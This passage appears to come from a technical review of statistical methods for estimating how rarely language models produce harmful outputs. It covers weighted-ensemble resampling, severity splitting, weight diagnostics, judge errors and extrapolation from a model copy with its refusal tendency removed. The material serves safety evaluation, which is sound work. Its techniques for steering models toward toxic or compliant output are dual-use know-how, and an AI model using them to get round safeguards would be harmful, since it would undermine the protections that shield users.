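Both rival methods did worse than plain sampling, even though about 45% of their samples were toxic. The steered proposal's spread corresponds to a χ² of about 58,000, so its weakness was poor coverage rather than a shortage of toxic samples. The score-only bins also did worse than plain sampling, although 97% of their samples were toxic. The result for random bins fits the theory, because unnecessary multinomial resampling adds variance at every checkpoint.

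The gain of 2.16 is uncertain. The reference is based on only 13 toxic stories, which alone leaves a range of about 1.2 to 3.7 for the gain. The estimates are also very skewed, so a standard deviation from 40 runs is imprecise. The weighted-ensemble shares in the last column are all multiples of 1/34, so those rows may come from fewer than 40 runs. The table in the paper's main text shows only some of the bins tested, and another hybrid version had a gain of only 1.01. Liu and colleagues also compare each method's average estimate with the reference, but these differences mean little. The best version's average was 4.2% above the reference, with a standard error of about 25%.

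The second test used Llama-3.1-8B and prompts from StrongREJECT, with only five runs of 1,024 samples each. The table gives each method's average estimate and the standard deviation across runs, in percent. The last row is calculated from the reference rates.

| | Disinformation | Hate and harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 10,000 plain samples | 2.59 | 3.79 | 0.25 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 0 ± 0 |
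| Steered proposal | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.57 ± 0.13 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 0.40 ± 0.15 |
| Weighted ensemble, hybrid | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |
| Plain sampling, 1,024 samples | ± 0.50 | ± 0.60 | ± 0.16 |

The hybrid version came closest to the reference in all three categories, but its estimates varied less than those of plain sampling only for illegal goods, the rarest category. With five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, so even that advantage could be due to chance. Illegal goods was also the only category in which the hybrid version's samples were harmful much more often than those from plain sampling. Its hit rates in the three categories were 2.9%, 2.3% and 0.6%.

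For disinformation and hate, every method's average was below the reference, although the methods are unbiased in theory. Five runs may have been too few to include the rare high estimates. The steered proposal hardly raised the hit rate in this test and lowered it in two categories, so it is a weak version of the approach, and the comparison gives little evidence about a well-tuned proposal. The harm rates were between 0.25% and 4%, so the results don't show how any of these methods would perform at 0.01%.

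Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that the event became more than six times as common, then re-estimated its probability from the old samples. The estimates from the twisted and steered methods were about 60% too low. The three hybrid versions of weighted ensemble had errors of 1% to 2%, and the version with score-only bins had an error of 14%. The twisted and steered proposals had concentrated on the original event and seldom produced the newly included stories, while the target model had written every weighted-ensemble sample.

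The hybrid bins require access to the model's internal representations. An evaluator without that access can form bins from the judge's score alone, if the interface allows partial answers to be continued. Every checkpoint then requires additional calls to the judge, which are not included when measuring the gains in samples.

### Splitting by severity

Multilevel splitting also discards unpromising samples and copies the rest, but its stages are levels of severity instead of stretches of text. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

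P(score ≥ final level) = P(score ≥ level 1) · P(score ≥ level 2, given level 1) · …

At each level, the algorithm keeps the samples that reach it, copies them to replace the others, and moves the copies apart with a Markov chain that stays above the level. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of samples that reached each level. Suppose there are four levels and 10% of 500 samples reach each one, which gives a probability of 0.0001. If the Markov chain made every set of samples fully independent, the relative error would be 27%. Plain sampling would need about 135,000 samples to match this, compared with 2,000 for the four sets of 500.

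Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often random inputs trigger a rare next token. They move the copies through the space of the model's final internal activations, which allows small steps that text does not. Idealised splitting is unbiased, but their Markov chain follows a fitted distribution of activations, and any mismatch with the true distribution biases the estimate. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model.

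*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to whole prompts. Its system, RareTrap, draws a random vector and converts it into a prompt using the token embeddings of a second model. It then sends the prompt to the target model and scores the response by its length or repetitiveness. RareTrap needs only the target model's responses, so it also works on commercial models, and it produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. The target model always chooses its most probable token, so all the randomness is in the prompts. The resulting probability depends on the second model used to generate those prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate in real use.

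Neither method resamples partly written answers or measures the harm rate of a fixed prompt. To estimate that rate by splitting, an evaluator would need a graded severity score, because a verdict of 0 or 1 has no intermediate levels. The evaluator would also need a way to make copies of a finished answer differ, such as Dorman and colleagues' method of rewriting its ending.

### Loss of diversity

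Repeated resampling can leave many copies of a few openings. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* examines this problem in particle filters that solve mathematics problems. A reward model scores the partial solutions, and its early scores are often much higher than the solutions' chances of being correct. A few partial solutions then receive nearly all the weight, and the filter drops others that could have succeeded.

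The proposed remedy flattens the resampling weights in the first half of a solution whenever the effective sample size is low. On 128 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 60% to 66%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 70% to 71%. The first gain is only eight more problems solved, so it is modest evidence that the remedy works.

An evaluator could flatten the weights in the same way, but would have to correct each copy's weight, as in the unequal-weight schemes described earlier. Otherwise the estimated harm rate would be biased.

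Among particle methods for language models, the mathematics filter uses systematic resampling, Ahmadi and colleagues use chopthin, and Liu and colleagues use multinomial draws within bins. None of this work appears to have tested sorted stratified resampling on a harm rate, so the case for it rests on the variance formulas. The simplest test would keep Liu and colleagues' bins and change only the draws within them. It would need far more than 40 runs, because detecting a 10% reduction in variance would take about 1,600 runs of each version even if the estimates were normally distributed.

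## Checking the weights and reporting the error

The error figures in the worked example assumed a known hit rate and a known spread of weights. In a real evaluation, the evaluator has to estimate both from the same 500 outputs used to estimate the harmful-output rate. The weights can show that an estimate is bad but not that it is good, so the evaluator also needs checks that don't depend on them.

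### Effective sample size

The simplest check is the average of all the weights, which should be close to one if the proposal covers everything the target model writes. In the worked example, the average has a standard error of about 0.02, so an error that makes every weight 21 times too large, like the truncation error described earlier, would be obvious. But harmful outputs account for only one ten-thousandth of the total weight, so their weights could be badly wrong without noticeably changing the average.

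The effective sample size over all outputs has the same weakness. In the worked example, it remains about 400 even if one of the 100 harmful outputs has nearly all the harmful weight. It can also be misleadingly low. If 99% of the proposal's outputs are harmful, it is only about 5, although μ̂ then has an error of 0.45%.

For μ̂, the useful version includes only the harmful outputs:

harmful effective sample size = (Σ wᵢhᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²hᵢ.

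It leads directly to an estimate of the error:

relative standard error = √(1/(harmful effective sample size) − 1/N).

With 100 equally weighted harmful outputs, the harmful effective sample size is 100 and the error is 8.9%. If the weights have a relative spread of 3, the effective sample size falls to about 10 and the error rises to 31%.

The version for harmful outputs is not very informative when the sample contains only one or two of them, because a single weight always counts as perfectly even. When Yang and colleagues train a proposal, they therefore use the version for all outputs until the event appears in at least 10% of a batch, then switch to the version for outputs that contain the event.

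The evaluator should calculate the effective sample size before resampling, because resampling to equal weights hides how concentrated the original weights were. Suppose one of the 100 harmful outputs holds 90% of the harmful weight, so that the harmful effective sample size is 1.2. If the evaluator resamples the harmful outputs to 100 copies, about 90 of them will be the same text, but the formula will give an effective sample size of 100 because all the copies have equal weight. The evaluator should also keep a record of which original output each copy came from.

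### Required sample size

Even before resampling, a high harmful effective sample size cannot rule out under-coverage, because it describes only the harmful outputs in the sample.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* proves that the estimated variance is a flawed test of whether a sample is large enough. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below the tolerance, and it is the same for every target distribution and proposal. The sample size actually needed can be arbitrarily large, so the test must sometimes pass too early. For a tolerance of 0.1, the proof's upper limit on the size at which the test will probably pass is about 10³⁰³, which is too large to be useful in practice. The paper also gives an example in which the test misleads at ordinary sample sizes. It reweights sets of 100 fair coin tosses to represent a coin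 that lands heads 70% of the time. The average weight should be one. Over sample sizes of up to a million, its estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

The paper suggests instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting a sample only if this average is below a threshold such as 1%. For random paths that never cross themselves on a 10 × 10 grid, the share was above 20% with 1,000 paths and tiny with 100,000. An evaluator can calculate the same share among harmful outputs. But this check can also miss under-coverage. In the paper's example, the target distribution puts half its probability on one point out of many. A proposal that picks all points equally often will usually miss that point, and the weights it produces will all be equal, so the sample can still pass the check.

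The same paper's rule for the required sample size, mentioned earlier, can be written as e^L, where

L = log(1/r) + average of log(p_H/q_H) over the target model's harmful outputs.

If the sample is much smaller than e^L and the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average, the estimate will probably be too low. If the sample is e^t times as large as e^L, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4), plus a term for unusually large weights. In the worked example with equal harmful weights, e^L is 5. A sample of 500 is 100 times as large, so the bound is 32%, but the actual average error is about 7%.

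An evaluator has to estimate L from the sample, and the paper warns that such estimates probably fail in the same way as the estimated variance. The earlier proposal requires a sample size of about 50, but a run that contains none of the neglected kind of harm gives an estimate of 5. An evaluator can therefore use the rule to reject a sample that is clearly too small, but should not use it to conclude that a sample is large enough.

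### Repeating the run with a new proposal

Repeating the estimate with the same proposal is a weak test of coverage. Suppose the outputs that account for half of the true harmful-output rate appear, on average, only once in 10,000 samples from the proposal. Ten runs of 500 samples then have a 61% chance of missing those outputs entirely, in which case all ten estimates would be close to 0.00005, half the true rate of 0.0001.

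A proposal built differently, for example with other training examples or another surrogate, may have different gaps, but comparing the two estimates is not enough to reveal them. Suppose proposal A produces the first kind of harm in 20% of its outputs and the second kind once in 10,000, while proposal B does the reverse. Each usually gives an estimate near 0.00005, so the estimates match even though both are wrong.

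The evaluator can find the problem by scoring each proposal's harmful outputs under the other. An output of the second kind, drawn from B, would have a weight of 0.5 if A had produced it, 2,000 times the typical weight of A's harmful outputs. This shows at once that A neglects it. The evaluator can then draw 250 outputs from each proposal and give every output the weight

p(x) / (½q_A(x) + ½q_B(x)).

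Both kinds of harm now have the same weight, and the estimate is close to 0.0001 with an error of 8.9%. But if both proposals undersample the same kind of harm, this check won't detect it.

To summarise the spread of repeated estimates, Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|.

A quantile log error of 1 corresponds to their factor-of-ten standard, described earlier. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that gives zero in more than 5% of runs has an infinite quantile log error. With 128 outputs per estimate, the trained proposals had an average quantile log error of 1.17, or a factor of about 15, on 60 token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

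For those repeats, Yang and colleagues drew 500 batches per event from a single frozen proposal. The figures therefore include sampling error but not variation between training runs. To include both, an evaluator has to retrain the proposal for each repeat.

The quantile log error also requires a known μ, so its main use is to test a method on events with reliable reference probabilities before applying it to harm. It takes many runs to measure, because the largest error in 20 runs is smaller than the true 95th percentile 36% of the time, and reducing this to 5% takes 59 runs. It also ignores the worst 5% of results. One of the proposals described earlier gives an estimate about ten times too high once in 100 runs, which would not affect its quantile log error.

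### Standard errors after stratified and systematic draws

If every output has a verdict, the evaluator can calculate the resampling variance exactly from the slice formula. But when stratified draws select the outputs for grading, the evaluator sees only one verdict per slice and can't tell from it how much verdicts vary within that slice.

A common solution is to pair neighbouring slices. Let y be the contribution of each draw to the estimate, which is simply the verdict when the copies have equal weights. The estimated variance is

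(1/m²) Σ (y₁ − y₂)², summed over the m/2 pairs.

This estimate is too high on average, because the difference between two draws includes any difference between the average values of their slices. Sorting the samples first makes neighbouring slices more alike and usually reduces the excess. The evaluator can avoid the excess by cutting the line into m/2 wider slices and making two independent draws in each. The same formula is then unbiased, although the wider slices lose some of the benefit of stratification.

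The next table compares the two designs on the five-sample example with four draws.

| Design | Order | True variance | Average estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per slice, neighbours paired | Original | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| One draw per slice, neighbours paired | Sorted by verdict | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Two draws per wider slice | Original | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Two draws per wider slice | Sorted by verdict | 0.02 | 0.02 |

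Neither formula helps if the draws find no harm. All the differences are then zero, and so is the estimated variance.

These formulas cover only the error from grading some of the outputs. The 10,000 ungraded outputs in the earlier example are themselves a random sample, so the evaluator must add the variance of μ̂. An approximate estimate from the graded outputs is

(1/N) · [(1/N) Σ wᵢ²hᵢ/aᵢ − (estimate)²],

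where aᵢ is again the output's chance of selection.

A single systematic draw has no unbiased variance estimate, because one random number fixes all the points and the whole set amounts to one observation. In the counter-example described earlier, the harmful share after resampling is either 0.5 or 1, and its true standard deviation is 0.25. When the share is 1, every copy is harmful, so any formula based on differences between copies gives zero. When it is 0.5, the usual formula for independent draws gives 0.022.

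An evaluator who prefers systematic resampling can replace one draw of 500 points with ten draws of 50, each with its own random start. The spread of the ten results gives an unbiased variance estimate. In the counter-example, each of the ten sets is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so the evaluator would notice the problem.

### Copies of the same opening

Resampling during generation creates outputs that share their opening text. Suppose a weighted-ensemble run ends with 50 harmful outputs of equal weight, all descended from one partial output at an early checkpoint. An evaluator who treats them as independent would calculate a relative error of 14%. But the result depended on finding that one opening, so the true error is probably 100% or more.

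Particle-filter researchers can estimate the variance from a single run by recording which particles descend from which, then comparing whole families of related particles instead of individual ones. Lee and Whiteley (2015), in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, proved that their variance estimates converge to the true large-sample variance as the number of particles grows. They also split the variance into one part for each time step, which shows where more particles would help most.

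After many resampling steps, most of the surviving particles may descend from a few early ancestors, which leaves few families to compare. The method in *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* (Olsson and Douc, 2017) traces only the recent part of each particle's ancestry. This makes the variance estimate stable over long runs but introduces some bias. The method in *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (Mastrototaro and Olsson, 2022) automatically adjusts how far back it traces, and it also works for filters that resample only when necessary.

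Weighted ensemble resamples within bins, so an evaluator would have to adapt these formulas. Repeating the whole run from the first token and using the spread of the results to estimate the error is simpler. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is approximately normal when the number of walkers is large, which would justify the usual interval of two standard errors on either side. But in their story test, over 90% of the runs with random bins found no harm, so the estimates were far from normally distributed. When results look like this, the evaluator should report every individual estimate.

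### What a zero estimate means

If n plain samples from the target model contain no harmful output, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 500 samples the limit is 0.6%.

If 500 outputs from an altered model contain no harm, the same calculation puts an upper limit of 0.6% on the proposal's hit rate. It doesn't limit the target model's harm rate, because the proposal may under-cover the target's harmful outputs. Limiting that rate also requires a limit on the weights, which the defensive mixture described earlier provides. If a tenth of the outputs come from the target model, no weight can exceed 10, so the harm rate is below about 6%. The 50 plain samples in the mixture would give the same limit on their own.

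Even a nonzero estimate from such a mixture, say 0.0001, does not rule out another kind of harm that is absent from the sample and has a rate of several per cent. To show that the harm rate is below 0.001 without relying on the proposal's coverage, an evaluator needs about 3,000 plain samples, none of them harmful.

Resampling can also produce a zero by selecting no harmful outputs. As shown earlier, 500 equally weighted copies usually contain none even when the original sample has 100, so a zero after resampling adds no evidence. In the 200-grade example, finding no harm among the 152 graded outputs of the low group limits the harmful share of that group's weight to about 2%, which is about 11 times the true harmful share of all the outputs.

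Even a correct estimate near zero applies only to one wording, as the rewordings tested by Angell and colleagues showed.

### Variation between prompts

When an evaluator estimates the harm rate for many prompts, the estimates differ partly because the prompts do and partly because of sampling error. If the errors are independent, the two parts add up:

variance of the estimates = variance between prompts + average squared standard error.

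The evaluator can estimate how much the true rates vary between prompts by subtracting the sampling variance within prompts from the variance of the estimates. Suppose the estimates for 100 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.003, and each has a standard error of typically 0.001. The true rates then have a standard deviation of about 0.0028. If the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, the average rate has a standard error of 0.0003. Removing all the sampling error within prompts would only reduce this to 0.00028, so the effort would be better spent on more prompts. But if the evaluator wants the average for these particular 100 prompts, only the error within prompts matters, and the standard error is 0.0001.

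The highest estimate needs more caution than the average. Suppose that 25 rewordings of a request all have a harm rate of 0.0001, and that each estimate has a 1% chance of being about ten times too high. The largest of the 25 will then be about ten times too high in 22% of cases. The evaluator should draw a fresh sample for any prompt chosen because of its high estimate.

Predictions of the worst case are sensitive to the same error. Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a harm rate above a threshold as

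1 − (share of tested prompts at or below the threshold)ⁿ.

If every true rate is 0.0001 but 1% of the estimates are ten times too high, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts has a rate above 0.0005, when the true chance is zero.

They tested this formula on 7,725 prompts, 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, using a random 30% to predict the rest. They say they split the prompts individually, so nearly every request probably had rewordings in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

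### Errors by the judge

In the worked example, each harmless output has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly marks one as harmful, the error adds 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true harm rate. The 100 truly harmful outputs together add only 0.0001.

If the judge flags one harmless output in 1,000, a sample with 400 harmless outputs has a 33% chance of containing at least one false positive. Two thirds of runs are therefore unaffected, and the others give an estimate at least 26 times too high. If the harmful outputs have equal weights and the judge misses 10% of them at random, the estimate is only 10% too low.

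If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the average error is easy to correct. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = sμ + f(1 − μ), so μ = (measured rate − f)/(s − f).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.001, a run without a false positive has a measured rate of 0.00009 and a corrected estimate of −0.001. A run with one false positive has a corrected estimate of about +0.0018. No single corrected estimate is useful, although the estimates are right on average.

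The correction also requires a very precise value of f. To reduce the error in f to a tenth of the harm rate, people would have to label about 10 million harmless outputs. They would have to draw those outputs from the target model, or weight them as if they had, because a judge's error rate may differ on the altered model's text.

A better solution is to have people read the flagged outputs with the largest weights. A false positive on a typical harmless output weighs 2,500 times as much as a typical harmful output, so it will be among those they read. It also reduces the harmful effective sample size from 100 to about 1.1. The evaluator must not discard such an output without reading it, because reading is the only way to distinguish it from a truly harmful output with a large weight, which is the clearest available sign of under-coverage.

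The evaluator needs to grade samples of both flagged and unflagged outputs, because reading only the flagged ones misses harmful outputs that the judge passed. The measured rate also depends on the score threshold for counting an output as harmful. Angell and colleagues' main judge gives each output one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful.

### The cost of over- and underestimation

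An estimate that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while one that is too high may waste effort on a problem that hardly exists. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss function that lets an evaluator decide how much worse one error is than the other. With a true rate μ and an estimate μ̂, the loss is

∫ (t − μ)/(t + ε)^β dt, with t running from μ to μ̂.

The exponent β sets the balance between the two errors, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The table gives the loss when ε is close to zero, rescaled so that it doesn't depend on μ.

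| β | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

The best method in Parulekar and Liu's tests depended on β. Their splitting method generally did best at β = 1.5, the value used for the results described earlier. At β = 2, the strongest previous method did best because it tended to overestimate and so avoided the heavier penalty on underestimates. The reference values for the rarest events were also uncertain. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion inputs used to compute the reference contain only about four examples, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

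ε determines how bad an estimate of zero is. With β = 2 and ε at a thousandth of μ, a zero costs about 150 times as much as a tenfold underestimate, so a few zeros can decide a comparison. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, however, the ranking of the methods stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

An evaluator who is unsure of μ minimises the expected loss by reporting the average of its plausible values, whatever β is, so deliberately exaggerating the estimate does not help. An evaluator who worries more about underestimates should choose a method that produces fewer of them and report an upper limit beside the estimate.

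### Extrapolation as a cross-check

A second estimate made without importance weights can reveal errors that checking the weights would miss. In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated a harm rate by extrapolating from less safe versions of the model. They made these versions by blending the logits (the scores that determine next-token probabilities) of Qwen 3 4B at each token with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The blend runs from 0 for the altered copy to 1 for the original model.

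Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate was roughly a straight line as the blend changed. The procedure uses this pattern:

1. Start at a blend of 0.95 and move towards 0 in steps of 0.05, with 10 outputs at each step, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
2. Go back towards 1, with 13 to 100 outputs at each step, and stop when none of them comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the rates and extend it to 1.

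Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests from the HarmBench collection that the original model never complied with in 100 outputs. They tried to identify which of these prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 outputs. The method did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs. This test measures how well the method ranks prompts, but not how accurate its estimated rates are, since the score would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high.

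The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the altered copy as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to bring a proposal closer to the target model.

The extrapolated rate can be very sensitive to small counts. Suppose 30% of outputs comply at a blend of 0.5 and 1 in 100 comply at 0.75. The line through these points gives a rate of 0.00033 for the original model. If 2 in 100 had complied at 0.75, the rate would be 0.0013, four times as high. Fitting more points makes the estimate steadier, but stopping at the first blend where no outputs comply tends to keep results near the end of the line that are high by chance, which biases the estimate upwards.

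Kinds of harm that fade at different rates can cause the opposite error. If one kind is common in the altered copy but fades quickly, and another is less common but fades slowly, the second may account for most of the original model's harm while contributing little to the fitted points. The true curve then flattens, and the straight line falls below it.

Extrapolation is a useful cross-check because its errors have different causes from those of importance sampling. Errors in the weights do not affect it, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 makes little difference because most of the fitted rates are above 1%. If the extrapolated and weighted estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong, and the evaluator should first look for neglected kinds of harm and false positives. Agreement within a factor of ten is reassuring, but not conclusive if the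 proposal and the altered copy have the same gaps.

### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge an estimated harm rate:

- the prompts and how the evaluator chose them, the target model's temperature and any truncation
- the judge, its threshold for harm, and the result of any human check of the heaviest flagged outputs
- how the evaluator built the proposal, the number of outputs, the number judged harmful and the average weight
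- the harmful effective sample size and the largest share of the harmful weight, both calculated before any resampling
- any resampling or selection for grading, with the scheme, the sort key and the number of different original outputs that remained
- the standard error, the method behind it, and every estimate from repeated runs, including zeros
- the number of plain samples from the target model and the upper limit they give
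- for several prompts, the variation between prompts separately from the error within them
- the result of any cross-check by another method
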